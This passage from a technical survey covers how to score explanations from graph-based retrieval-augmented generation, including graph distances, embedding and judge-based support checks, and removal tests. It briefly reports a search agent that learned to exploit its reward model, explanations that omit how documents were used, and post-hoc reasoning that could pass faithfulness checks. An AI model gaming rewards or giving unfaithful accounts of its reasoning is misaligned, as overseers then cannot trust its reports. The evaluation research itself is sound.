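The easiest way to compare two graphs is to embed their nodes and compute the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of vectors, but this ignores the edges. Suppose the retrieved triple is (London, located in, United Kingdom) and the explanation reverses it to (United Kingdom, located in, London). Both contain the same two entities, so the distance is 0 and the false claim gets a perfect score.

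Togninalli and colleagues' Wasserstein Weisfeiler-Lehman method adds information about each node's surroundings. It relabels every node in rounds, and each new label encodes the node's previous label and those of its neighbours. The ground distance between two nodes is the share of their labels, across all rounds, that differ. The method uses these ground distances to compute the Wasserstein distance D, which it converts to a similarity with exp(−λD), where λ is a setting.

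As an example, compare the stated path for *Inception* with a version that goes through citizenship:

- *Inception* – Nolan – London – United Kingdom
- *Inception* – Nolan – United Kingdom – London

The entities are the same, so the node-only distance is 0. After one round, each node has two labels, its name and a label for its neighbourhood. *Inception* has the same neighbour in both graphs. Nolan, London and the United Kingdom keep their names but have different neighbours, so each differs on one of its two labels. The distance is (0 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2) / 4 = 0.375. This distance distinguishes the two routes, but Togninalli and colleagues treat edges as undirected and leave detailed edge attributes to future work, so the distance is still 0 for the reversed London triple and for a triple that changes "citizen of" to "born in".

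The Gromov-Wasserstein distance compares structure without comparing the nodes themselves. Let *C₁(i, k)* describe the relation between nodes *i* and *k* in the first graph, for example the number of steps between them, and let *C₂(j, l)* do the same for the second. The distance comes from the coupling that best preserves these internal relations:

GW = min over π of Σᵢⱼₖₗ |C₁(i, k) − C₂(j, l)|^q πᵢⱼ πₖₗ.

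The plain version ignores names, so it treats the path from *Inception* to the United Kingdom as identical to one from *Jaws* through Steven Spielberg and Cincinnati to the United States. This makes it unsuitable for checking explanations.

Vayer, Chapel and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Transport for structured data with application on graphs*, combined the two approaches in the fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance:

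FGW = min over π of Σᵢⱼₖₗ [(1 − α) d(aᵢ, bⱼ)^q + α |C₁(i, k) − C₂(j, l)|^q] πᵢⱼ πₖₗ.

*aᵢ* and *bⱼ* are node features, such as embedded names. The distance depends only on the features at α = 0 and only on the structure at α = 1. *A Novel Sliced Fused Gromov-Wasserstein Distance* (2025) reverses the two ends of α, so a reported value is hard to interpret without the formula. Vayer and colleagues designed their version for undirected graphs with labelled nodes, and it also gives the reversed London triple a distance of 0.

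### Direction and relation labels

Chowdhury and Mémoli (2018), in *The Gromov-Wasserstein distance between networks and stable network invariants*, account for direction by allowing the weight from *i* to *k* to differ from the weight from *k* to *i*. But their distance still ignores names. An arrow from London to the United Kingdom has the same shape as one from the United Kingdom to London, so the distance between the original triple and the reversed one is again 0. A score needs both names and direction to detect the reversal.

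*Exploiting Edge Features in Graphs with Fused Network Gromov-Wasserstein Distance* (Yang, Labeau and d'Alché-Buc, 2023) defines a distance that compares node features, directed edges and edge features, which can hold relation labels. Suppose node names and directed edges each get half the weight, and any mismatch counts as 1. If the coupling matches London and the United Kingdom each with itself, the names agree, but two of the four ordered pairs of nodes disagree about whether there is an edge. The total is 1/2 × 2/4 = 0.25. Swapping the two entities would make the edges agree but add 0.5 for the names. The distance is therefore 0.25, so the reversal now affects the score.

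Graph edit distance is the lowest total cost of the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one graph into another. *On the unification of the graph edit distance and graph matching problems* (2021) traces it to a 1979 paper by Tsai and colleagues. It edits nodes and edges, whereas the path edit distance used for reference paths edits whole triples. If every operation has a cost of 1 and edges have a direction, reversing the London triple has a cost of 2, for one deletion and one insertion, and changing "citizen of" to "born in" has a cost of 1. Some definitions leave out direction. For example, *On the Complexity of Graph Edit Distance in Restricted Graph Classes* (2026) defines the distance for undirected graphs with labels on both nodes and edges.

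The table shows which changes can affect each score in its standard form.

| Measure | Entity names | Connections | Direction | Relation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein on nodes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Wasserstein Weisfeiler-Lehman | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gromov-Wasserstein | No | Yes | No | No |
| Network Gromov-Wasserstein (Chowdhury and Mémoli) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fused Gromov-Wasserstein | Yes | Yes | No | No |
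| Fused network Gromov-Wasserstein (Yang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Graph edit distance | Yes | Yes | If edges are directed | If edges have labels |

For short stated paths, a simpler option than any of these is to treat each triple as one item and compare subject with subject, relation with relation, and object with object. If the ground distance is the share of the three parts that differ, the reversed London triple is 2/3 from the original, and a triple with only its relation changed is 1/3 away. The evaluator can then use one-sided transport on the triples and check separately that the path is connected. Where wording varies, the evaluator can compare the parts using embeddings instead of exact matching.

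Raw edit distances also depend on graph size. *Extracting ontology-compliant knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated materials* (2026) points out that a distance of 1 on a graph with two nodes is worse than a distance of 2 on a graph with 20, so it divides the distance between two graphs by the largest distance given by any transformation it considers for them.

*GRAPHEVAL* shows how many of these choices can go into one score. It turns each written explanation into a graph of facts and dependencies, and approximates the edit distance by matching nodes and edges separately. The cost of matching two nodes is the cosine distance between their embeddings. It then divides by the average number of nodes to get a normalized distance, *nGED*, and combines this with *S*, the cosine similarity of the two conclusions:

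similarity = 0.4 S + 0.6 exp(−5 nGED²).

In the paper's example, two explanations for why someone should plug in a laptop have *nGED* = 0.18 and *S* = 0.98. Their similarity is 0.90, so the final distance is 0.10. The edit-distance part does not require matched edges to connect matched nodes, so it can miss a reversed dependency.

*GRAPHEVAL* compares 20 explanations from the same model with one another, not with retrieved evidence. Greater disagreement among them correlated with lower faithfulness, as judged by tests that intervene on the reasoning, in 16 of 18 combinations of model and question set. Most of the correlations were weak, and only two were stronger than −0.3. Replacing all the explanations for a question with near-copies of one raised the agreement score to around 0.9, so a model that repeats the same false explanation would score just as well.

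### Which two things the score compares

Papers use these scores for three different comparisons. Suppose an evaluator removes (Nolan, born in, London) from the subgraph and the model still answers "United Kingdom". Using whole triples with a ground distance of 0 or 1, the results are:

| Comparison | Distance | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stated path with the original subgraph, one-sided | 0 | Whether the evidence contains the stated steps |
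| Original answer with the new answer | 0 | How much the removal changed the answer |
| Original subgraph with the altered subgraph | 0.2 | How much of the evidence changed |

Only the first comparison uses the explanation. The other two would give the same numbers if the model had stated a different path or none at all. The second comes closer to measuring causal influence, but it scores the removed triple. To score the explanation, an evaluator would also have to check whether the stated path contains the triples that mattered.

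Recent work on explaining language models relies heavily on the second comparison. Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, define the importance of a node or edge as one minus the cosine similarity between the answers with and without it. They then divide every importance score for a question by the highest one. The highest-scoring node or edge therefore always gets a 1, even if removing it changed only a word or two of the answer, so the unscaled scores are worth reporting as well. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) and *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) use word mover's distance to measure the effects of altered inputs. KG-SMILE makes both the second and third comparisons, using Wasserstein distance for answers and cosine similarity for graphs.

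To evaluate their method, Li and colleagues also compare the original answer with each node and edge, and treat the most similar ones as the correct explanation. In their example, the answer says that two characters set off to wash clothes, so the node "Clothes" counts as correct. This measures topical relevance. In the *Inception* example, it would probably favour (Nolan, citizen of, United Kingdom), which contains the answer, over (Inception, directed by, Christopher Nolan), which the model needs in order to identify whose birthplace to look for.

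## What comparison with the retrieved context cannot show

A statement in an explanation can closely resemble the retrieved evidence without being supported by it, and a fully supported statement may have played no part in producing the answer. Entailment models and language-model judges reduce the first problem but can't solve the second, because their only inputs are the evidence and the text the system wrote.

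### Similar statements can be wrong

"Nolan was born in London" and "Nolan was not born in London" have the same topic and differ by only one word, so an embedding model usually places them close together. A statement with a slightly wrong date, or with its subject and object swapped, also stays close to the original.

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested whether scores of this kind can detect hallucinations, which here are answers that the retrieved documents do not support. The test used three scores, each higher for a more suspicious answer:

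1. One minus the cosine similarity between the whole answer and the closest document.
2. One minus an entailment score. An entailment model estimates the probability that one text implies another. For each sentence in the answer, Sinha took the highest probability from any document, then kept the lowest of these values, so one unsupported sentence is enough to make an answer suspicious.
3. The share of content words in the answer that have no close match in the documents, meaning no word with a similarity of at least 0.3.

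The third score, like word mover's distance, ignores word order, so a claim that only swaps "Nolan" and "London" gets 0, the best possible value.

Sinha averaged the three scores and used conformal prediction to set a threshold that about 5% of known hallucinations score below. With 595 known hallucinations, the threshold is the 30th-lowest score. The detector flags any answer that scores at or above it, so it should catch about 95% of new hallucinations, provided that they resemble the known ones. The method does not limit false alarms, so a detector that flagged every answer would also meet the 95% target.

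| Question set | Hallucinations caught | Supported answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with swapped answers | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | 96.5% | 50% |

For Natural Questions, Sinha made the hallucinations by pairing each document with the answer to a different question. These were easy to detect because they scored 0.49 on average, while supported answers scored 0.11. HaluEval contains subtle errors written by ChatGPT, which averaged 0.33, against 0.30 for supported answers. Catching 95% of these errors meant lowering the threshold from 0.47 to 0.06, which was also below the supported answers' scores, so they would be flagged too.

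A detector that flagged answers at random would flag 95% of supported answers if it flagged enough to catch 95% of hallucinations. The scores were no better than this on HaluEval, slightly better on RAGTruth and clearly better on WikiBio. Lowering the target to 80% of hallucinations didn't help on HaluEval, where the detector still wrongly flagged 90% of supported answers.

Sinha also gave GPT-4o-mini each document and answer and asked for a one-word verdict. The model wrongly flagged 7% of the supported HaluEval answers but caught only 67% of the hallucinations. Sinha estimates that using the embedding scores to catch the same share would wrongly flag about 78% of the supported answers, which is worse than flagging at random.

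This is good evidence against relying on these scores to find subtle errors. The data do not establish Sinha's wider claim that the failure is a fundamental property of semantic similarity. The study has one author and uses answers from older models, such as GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama-2. It tests approximations of rival detectors instead of the originals. One approximation, a pair of entailment models, lowered the share of wrongly flagged answers on HaluEval to 57% while catching 93% of hallucinations. Some samples are also small. RAGTruth had 65 supported test answers, and WikiBio can have had only about 19, since 92% of its 238 texts were hallucinated.

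Sinha also says that the relation between score and hallucination reverses between WikiBio and HaluEval, and argues from this that newer models make errors that are harder to detect. But hallucinations had the higher reported average on both sets, at 0.162 against 0.066 on WikiBio and 0.332 against 0.302 on HaluEval. The argument may still be right, since Sinha read 30 examples from each set and found mostly invented facts in WikiBio and mostly subtle rewordings in HaluEval.

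### Where embeddings carry some signal

Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used embeddings to build a graph for each answer. The graph links a passage to a sentence of the answer if their cosine similarity is at least 0.4, and the answer's score depends mainly on how many sentences have a link. Shen scored 5,767 answers from RAGTruth. Supported answers scored higher on average than unsupported ones for three Llama-2 models, but lower for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B. Shen concludes that the GPT models hallucinate differently, by staying close to the wording of the passages.

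The reversal is weak evidence for this. The largest gap in the wrong direction was 0.038, for GPT-4, which probably had only about six hallucinated answers in the test set. The reversal also depends on the similarity threshold. When a link required a similarity of 0.6 or 0.7, supported answers scored higher for all six models, and most of the gaps were larger. Shen counts this as a failure because the split between model families disappears, but supported answers should score higher if the score is to be used to detect hallucinations.

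The signal was weak. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a random supported one, was 0.556, and guessing would give 0.5. Shen reports 0.669 after reversing the score for the GPT and Mistral models. But the AUROC was close to 0.5 both among those models' answers and among the other models' answers, so most of the gain must come from comparing answers across the two groups, which had very different hallucination rates.

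Embeddings did better on another task, telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, sampled ten answers to each question and used embeddings to measure how much the answers differed. A wide spread suggests that the model is guessing. This measure had an average AUROC of 0.793 across 30 combinations of model and question set.

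This doesn't contradict Sinha, because the method compares answers only with one another, not with retrieved evidence. Sankalpana and colleagues deliberately withheld the context passages for four of the five question sets. A model that gives the same unsupported answer ten times will look reliable. *LatentAudit* compared answers with their evidence, but it requires the model's internal activations, so an evaluator who has only the text can't use it.

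### Word overlap with a reference answer

BLEU and ROUGE are older scores that count the word sequences a generated text shares with a reference text. Question-answering evaluations usually use a correct answer as the reference, so these scores don't involve the retrieved evidence.

In *OntoKG-EQ*, Nasir, Saeed and colleagues (2026) describe a 2026 conference paper by Ahmad and Khan, "Evaluating GraphRAG for traceable and interpretable question answering". They report that Ahmad and Khan found that BLEU and ROUGE correlate only weakly with structural grounding, meaning how well the graph backs an answer. When Ahmad and Khan removed graph retrieval, lexical accuracy held up although no traceable evidence remained. Nasir and colleagues do not give the size of the correlation.

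*RAGXplain* (2025) also finds that an answer's grounding can improve while its word overlap with the reference answer falls. The paper presents a tool that diagnoses RAG systems and recommends changes. After the tool's developers followed its recommendations, adherence to the retrieved context rose by 0.05 to 0.27 across the datasets. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, however, two word-overlap scores fell, BLEU by as much as 0.10 and ROUGE-1 by as much as 0.11. One reason is that a well-grounded answer may be longer than the short reference or use a different form of a name.

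Overlap is also an unreliable measure of answer quality. In *Beyond BLEU*, Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues compared automatic scores with expert ratings of answers about botany and found that BLEU, ROUGE and the embedding-based BERTScore often misrepresented quality. In *When to use Graphs in RAG*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that scores for final answers reveal little about what a graph contributed, so their benchmark evaluates graph construction, retrieval and generation separately. The generation stage checks whether the answer agrees with the retrieved context, so it too measures support.

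### Checking support claim by claim

Claim-by-claim checks such as Ragas can take each verdict from an entailment model or a judge (a language model prompted to decide). The evaluator also has to choose which evidence to pair with each claim and how to combine the verdicts into one score.

Cosine similarity can't show which of two sentences entails the other, because it is the same in either order. For example, "Nolan was born in London, in the United Kingdom" implies "Nolan was born in the United Kingdom", but the reverse doesn't hold.

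Checking a claim against only part of its evidence can make a supported claim look unsupported. For example, "The director of *Inception* was born in the United Kingdom" depends on all three triples in the stated path. Sinha's entailment score compares each sentence with one document at a time, so this claim would score poorly if the facts were in separate documents. Giving the entailment model the whole path at once avoids the problem.

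How verdicts are combined matters more for a path than for an ordinary answer. A three-step path with one false step still gets a Ragas score of 2/3, even though the false step breaks the chain. For a stated path, reporting the lowest verdict, as Sinha does, or requiring every claim to pass is better.

*Knowledge-Graph Based RAG System Evaluation Framework* (2025) extends the Ragas approach by modelling the relations between claims. Its scores agreed moderately to strongly with Ragas and with human ratings. They matched human ratings more closely than Ragas did when answers were totally right or totally wrong, but these are the easiest cases, and support checks most need to improve on subtle errors.

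Judges handle varied wording better than small entailment models, but they also make mistakes. For *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025), one author labeled 100 cases by hand. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the author on 85 of them, and Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model trained on Claude's labels, agreed on 91. With one annotator and 100 cases, the difference between the two models could easily be chance.

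Even moderate error rates can distort a result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 explanations contain an unsupported claim, and a judge performs as GPT-4o-mini did in Sinha's test. It catches 67 of them and wrongly flags 63 of the other 900. Nearly half of its 130 flags are false alarms, and the measured rate of unsupported explanations is 13% instead of 10%. If *m* is the measured rate, *c* the share of bad explanations that the judge catches and *w* the share of good ones that it wrongly flags, the corrected rate is

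(m − w) / (c − w) = (0.13 − 0.07) / (0.67 − 0.07) = 0.10.

An evaluator needs to estimate *c* and *w* from human labels on the same kind of explanation, because figures from another dataset may not apply. The correction fixes only the overall rate and doesn't identify which explanations the judge got wrong.

### Scoring a search agent's reasoning

A search agent retrieves several times while it works on a question. It writes some reasoning, sends a query, receives documents and reasons again, until it gives an answer. Zhou and colleagues score three of the links in this record:

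- **Reasoning to search.** Does the query follow from the reasoning just before it? An entailment model and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, each give a verdict.
- **Retrieved information to reasoning.** Is the next piece of reasoning grounded in the new documents and consistent with them? The judge gives a yes or no.
- **Reasoning to answer.** Does the last piece of reasoning support the answer? The simplest test is whether the answer's text appears in it.

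Their results for Natural Questions, using the judge for the first two links and text matching for the third, include:

| Agent | Correct answers | Reasoning to search | Information to reasoning | Reasoning to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 48.0% | 93.5% | 68.5% | 80.8% |
| Search-R1, also rewarded for format | 48.8% | 90.6% | 24.1% | 3.2% |
| ReSearch | 39.6% | 86.9% | 70.7% | 87.7% |
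| DeSA-7B | 46.8% | 62.7% | 25.5% | 57.5% |

The agents that answer more questions correctly don't always have better-supported reasoning. The agent in the second row answered slightly more questions correctly than the ordinary Search-R1, but Zhou and colleagues found that it often went straight from the documents to another query without discussing what it had found. Direct prompting without retrieval scored only 13.4% on the same set, so the agent probably did use the documents. The low scores for its reasoning are therefore evidence that it left this use out of its explanation, not that it ignored the documents.

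The result also depends heavily on the choice of checker. For the ordinary Search-R1, text matching found the answer in the last piece of reasoning 80.8% of the time, while the entailment model accepted 58.3% of cases. Zhou and colleagues found that the entailment model often rejected coherent reasoning because the answers were so short, so they used text matching. But text matching can accept incoherent reasoning, because it ignores how the reasoning arrives at the answer.

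VERITAS, a training method from Zhou and colleagues, rewards an agent for well-supported reasoning as well as for correct answers. Rewarding the link from retrieved information to reasoning raised the support score for that link from 60.8% to 69.7%, averaged over seven question sets, and correct answers from 43.1% to 44.7%. However, the same reward model guided the training and measured the gain in support. When Zhou and colleagues applied this reward from the start instead of phasing it in, the support score rose to 76.6%, but correct answers fell to 43.3%. They interpret this as the agent learning to exploit the reward.

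*Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CRAFT that uses similar checks. The model writes a plan, lists the documents it will use, reasons step by step and then answers. A judge checks that the reasoning follows the plan and cites only the listed documents, that those documents support its claims, and that the answer follows from the reasoning. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each need several documents, training a 7-billion-parameter model this way raised the share of passing explanations from 58.5% to 83.9% and the share of correct answers from 35.8% to 53.1%.

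This structure makes it easier to locate a bad step. But a model that chose its answer first could then write a plan, document list and chain of reasoning to match, and these would pass all four checks. CRAFT also rewards the model for listing the documents that the benchmark marks as relevant, whether or not it relied on them.

### Missing or wrong evidence

A support check can penalize an explanation for including a step that the model took without retrieved evidence. Suppose an answer takes three steps, and the retriever returns evidence for all but (London, located in, United Kingdom), which the model supplies from parametric memory. An explanation that states all three steps scores 2/3 because the context doesn't support one of them. If the explanation leaves out London's location, it scores 2/2, even though it is less complete.

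The evidence shown to a user can also omit data that the system used. OntoKG-EQ, Nasir and colleagues' system, answers analysts' questions by running queries on a graph of financial data, and shows the observations behind each finding. In an early version, two of the 21 findings were correct according to the full graph, but the evidence shown to the user left out the trading volumes that had decided them. Checking those explanations against the full graph would not have revealed the omission.

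A false claim can have full support if the evidence is wrong. Nasir and colleagues put 12 deliberate errors into their stock-market graph. The rules for valid data accepted all 12 altered graphs, and further checks on the findings, evidence and recorded sources flagged 10. Those checks missed a plausible change to a number that left the conclusion the same, and a false source that the researchers had entered consistently throughout the graph. Detecting such errors requires an independent calculation or a trusted outside source.

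### Full support without use

Retrieved evidence often contains the same fact more than once. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026) prints the evidence record for one answer, in which a graph fact and the retrieved passage both state that a questionnaire called DPCC-MS measures doctor-patient communication. Both sources support an answer that repeats this fact, so even a perfect support check couldn't show which one the model used, or whether it used either.

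*GraphRAGProv* (2026) makes the same point about retrieved paths. Its system avoids the problem by translating each question into a formal database query and returning the result as the answer. It also records which facts produced the result and links them to the source text, so the explanation describes the actual computation. The answer can still be wrong if the query misrepresents the question or the graph contains a fact extracted incorrectly from the source text. Coverage can also be limited. For example, an earlier system, KAG, answered between 18% and 34% of questions from retrieved subgraphs on three benchmarks.

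In some systems, the language model receives the retrieved triples as vectors instead of text. A graph neural network produces these vectors by repeatedly mixing each entity's information with that of its neighbours. Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues (2026) note in *Ex-GraphRAG* that no exact formula then gives each entity's influence on the network's output. Their replacement network adds up separate contributions, so an evaluator can read off how much each entity contributed to the language model's input, but not which parts of that input determined the answer.

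An explanation that repeats the whole subgraph gets perfect scores for support, two-sided Wasserstein distance, path precision and coverage. A program with no connection to the answering model could produce the same explanation by pasting in the retriever's output. Close copying can also produce a high embedding score despite an error. In one of Shen's examples, GPT-4 explained how to clean under a laptop keyboard without removing the keys. Its answer got the maximum score of 1.00 because the wording closely followed the passages, even though they did not support one of the steps.

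An explanation that accurately reports weak reasoning can score lower than one copied from the retrieved context. Suppose the model inferred Nolan's birthplace from his citizenship. A faithful explanation would say that Nolan directed *Inception*, that he is a UK citizen and that he was therefore born in the United Kingdom. If the support check uses only the triples that this explanation cites, the third claim fails because citizenship does not imply birthplace, and the explanation scores 2/3. An explanation that copies the three-triple path scores 3/3, even though the model did not use that path.

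## Removing parts of the graph to see whether the answer changes

To find out whether a model used a triple, an evaluator can remove it from the input and ask the question again. If the answer changes, the original answer probably depended on the triple. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have had another way to reach it.

### The procedure

The test has four steps:

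1. Ask the question with the logged subgraph and record the answer.
2. Remove or alter one part of the subgraph, keeping the rest of the prompt, the model and its settings the same.
3. Ask the question again.
4. Measure how far the new answer differs from the original, then restore the part and repeat with the next one.

RAG-Ex, a method for document-based systems, removes words or sentences from the retrieved text. *KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to graphs by removing a node, an edge or a whole triple. XGRAG (Li and colleagues) removes nodes or edges, or replaces an entity's name with a synonym.

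These removals differ in size because when XGRAG removes a node, it also removes every triple that contains it. Removing Nolan from the *Inception* subgraph would delete three of its five triples, while removing the "born in" edge would delete one. Nolan could therefore get a higher score simply because removing it deletes more of the evidence.

The evaluator should edit the logged subgraph, not the underlying database. If the retriever runs again after a deletion, it may find a replacement, and the test would then measure what the whole system can recover.

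For short answers, the simplest measure is whether the answer changed, counting variants such as "UK" and "United Kingdom" as the same answer. Longer answers need a graded measure, such as embedding distance. Some methods also count a loss of correctness. *Knowledge Dependency Estimation for Reliable Question Answering* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives loss of correctness a weight of 0.4 and the change in the answer a weight of 0.6. For explanation fidelity, only the change matters, because a model can also rely on a triple to reach a wrong answer.

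### Necessity and sufficiency

A stated path usually has several triples, so an evaluator can test them as a group. The path is necessary if removing it changes the answer, and sufficient if the model gives the same answer when it receives only the path.

The standard scores come from research on graph neural networks, many of which classify graphs such as molecules. Let *G* be the retrieved subgraph, *P* the stated path, and *p(·)* the probability that the model gives to its original answer when it receives the triples in brackets. Averaged over questions,

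Fid+ = average of [p(G) − p(G without P)]

Fid− = average of [p(G) − p(P)].

Higher is better for Fid+, which measures necessity, and lower is better for Fid−, which measures sufficiency. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, describes these scores along with versions based on accuracy, and notes that the probability-based versions are more sensitive. Researchers still use these scores, for example in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026). *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar, 2025) uses absolute differences, so a rise in probability counts as much as a fall.

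Many commercial models don't reveal probabilities. The documentation for PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity*, a function in a software library, gives a version that needs only the final answers:

Fid+ = 1 − (share of answers that stay the same without P)

Fid− = 1 − (share of answers that stay the same with only P).

The version above suits explanations of the model. For explanations of the task, the library also has a version that compares predictions with the correct label.

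Suppose the model gives "United Kingdom" a probability of 0.95 with all five *Inception* triples, 0.80 without the stated path and 0.97 with only the stated path. Fid+ is 0.15 and Fid− is −0.02. If the model answers "United Kingdom" in all three runs, the answer-only versions of both scores are 0 and don't reflect the drop in confidence.

A language model can easily pass the sufficiency test. The three-triple path implies "United Kingdom", so a model that reads the path correctly will give that answer, even if it relied on the citizenship triple in the original run. Passing therefore shows only that the path could have produced the answer.

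An explanation that copies the whole subgraph passes both tests, because keeping only the explanation changes nothing and removing it leaves no evidence. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues acknowledge in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) that their improved scores don't solve this problem. Comparing only explanations of similar size partly solves it.

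### Altered graphs can be unlike normal inputs

Zheng and colleagues object to Fid+ and Fid− mainly because removing parts of a graph can leave one unlike any in the model's training data. In MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, a group of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms can make a molecule likely to cause mutations. The explanation for such a molecule has only two edges. A model trained on whole molecules may respond unpredictably to those two edges alone, so a change in its prediction may be weak evidence of what it used to classify the whole molecule.

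They address this problem by altering less of the graph. To measure necessity, they remove each edge of the explanation with 10% probability. To measure sufficiency, they keep the explanation and, on average, 90% of the other edges. They repeat this with different random choices and average the results.

Zheng and colleagues tested the remedy on graphs with known explanations. They damaged the explanations by dropping correct edges and adding wrong ones. A good Fid+ should fall as the damage grows, so its rank correlation with damage should be −1. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, the original Fid+ had correlations from −1.00 to +1.00, four of them positive. The revised score's correlation was −0.99 or lower in seven combinations but +1.00 in the eighth, where Zheng and colleagues suggest the model generalized poorly.

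This remedy works poorly on short paths. If each of three triples has a 10% chance of removal, all three remain 73% of the time (0.9³), and in those cases the test leaves the path unchanged. The objection is probably weaker for language models, because a prompt with four triples is about as normal as one with five. It still applies when removal leaves broken text, such as a relation with no object.

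### Why an unchanged answer is ambiguous

The *Inception* subgraph has two routes to "United Kingdom", and the model may also be able to produce the answer from its training. Each removal leaves at least one way to reach the same answer.

| Removed from the subgraph | How the model could still answer "United Kingdom" |
|---|---|
| (Nolan, born in, London) | Nolan's citizenship, or parametric memory |
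| (Nolan, citizen of, United Kingdom) | The stated path, or parametric memory |
| Both of these | Parametric memory, or a guess from the remaining triple about London |
| The whole stated path | Nolan's citizenship, if the model remembers who directed the film, or parametric memory of the answer |
| All five triples | Parametric memory |

If the answer stays the same after the triple giving Nolan's birthplace is removed, we can't tell from the outputs whether the model never used that triple or had used it and switched to another route to the answer once it was gone.

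Removing triples one at a time can give every triple an importance of 0. For example, a model that had not learned about Nolan in training could answer from either his birthplace or his citizenship, so its answer would change only if both were removed.

### Joint removal and counterfactual facts

The first remedy is to remove the possible routes together. If removing Nolan's birthplace or his citizenship alone doesn't change the answer but removing both does, the model needed at least one of them. The test doesn't show which one it used in the original run.

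Tong and colleagues tested how well removing one piece of information at a time predicts the effect of removing groups of pieces. Each question came with about 11 pieces, including retrieved passages and generated sub-questions, and many of them overlapped. On 500 questions, predictions based on one-at-a-time removal had a correlation of only 0.24 with the measured effects. A simple model that used only the number of missing pieces did better, at 0.39. Averaging each piece's effect over random combinations of the others raised the correlation to 0.57.

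Tong and colleagues' own estimator, Knot, reached 0.73, but they had trained it on the effects of removing groups. The low score for one-at-a-time removal is more useful here, although it comes from text passages and sub-questions, and graph triples may overlap more or less than those do.

Counterfactual facts can distinguish routes that joint removal can't. An evaluator could make each route lead to a different answer by changing Nolan's birthplace to Paris, replacing the London triple with (Paris, located in, France), and changing his citizenship to Canada. "France" would then point to the birthplace route, "Canada" to the citizenship triple, and "United Kingdom" to the model's parametric memory. This is stronger evidence than a removal because each source leads to a different answer. But it only shows which source the model uses when the sources conflict, and the model may behave differently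 when they agree.

### A run without retrieval

Asking the question with no triples shows whether the model could fall back on parametric memory. The result depends heavily on the prompt's instructions. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 125 questions based on Wikidata. A strict prompt told the model to use only the provided facts, and a permissive one let it add its own knowledge. The scores are F1, from 0 to 1.

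| Graph in the prompt | Permissive prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct subgraph | 0.627 | 0.579 |
| Subgraph for an unrelated question | 0.231 | 0.005 |
| None | 0.299 | 0.035 |

Without the graph, the score fell from 0.299 to 0.035 under the strict prompt, which instructed the models not to use their own knowledge. The models still had that knowledge but followed the instruction, so a low score under a strict prompt is poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge to answer.

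An evaluator needs two runs without retrieval. One should keep the original instructions, so that the missing graph is the only difference from the run with the graph. The other should invite the model to answer from its own knowledge, to check whether it already has the answer. Canedo retracted an earlier result because only the runs with a graph had used the strict prompt, which made the graph appear harmful on questions that needed three or four steps.

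Results in the table can be compared within each column but not between columns. The strict prompt also required a fixed answer format, and Canedo found that, when the graph was correct, changing how the scorer handled formats reversed the difference between the two prompts.

Scores can be lower with an unrelated subgraph than with no graph, so the two aren't interchangeable. Under the permissive prompt, the average score was 0.068 lower with the unrelated subgraph, although two of the six models showed no such drop.

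### Irrelevant removals and repeated runs

Any change to a prompt can alter the output slightly, so an evaluator should also remove triples that shouldn't matter, as a control. In the *Inception* subgraph, the DiCaprio triple is the obvious choice. The control should remove about as much text as the main test, from a similar position in the prompt. If removing the DiCaprio triple changes the answer as often as removing the triple for Nolan's birthplace, the change is only weak evidence that the system used the birthplace.

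Canedo ran a large version of this control. Each prompt had 50 triples, including those needed to reach the answer. Replacing surrounding triples with facts from an unrelated question changed F1 by only 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.019 to +0.031. Swapping the whole subgraph lowered F1 from 0.627 to 0.231 under the permissive prompt. The models therefore depended on something in the correct subgraph, but the swap also removed any other paths to the answer, so it doesn't show that they followed the intended one. The answer was missing from 33 of the 125 subgraphs, so the scores probably understate how useful the graph was on the other questions.

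A synonym swap is another useful control because it changes the wording but keeps the fact. If replacing "United Kingdom" with "Britain" has as large an effect as deleting the triple, the model is probably responding to the wording.

When the model samples its answers at random, an evaluator should run both the original and the altered prompt several times and compare how often the model gives a different answer. Suppose it does so in 2 of 20 runs with the original prompt and in 3 of 20 after a removal. A single pair of runs could have made the removed triple look important, but 20 runs of each prompt show that removing it has almost no effect.

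### What remains after a deletion

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, used both deletion and a run without retrieval. They tested a 382-million-parameter model that its developers had trained to look facts up in a database instead of memorizing them. If the training worked, deleting a fact from the database should make the system forget it.

For each fact, such as (United States, capital, Washington, D.C.), they compared three conditions:

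- **FULL:** the fact is in the database and retrieval is on.
- **DEL-ON:** the fact and its equivalents under other names are gone, but retrieval is on.
- **DEL-OFF:** the same entries are gone and retrieval is off.

They then classified any correct answers that survived the deletion:

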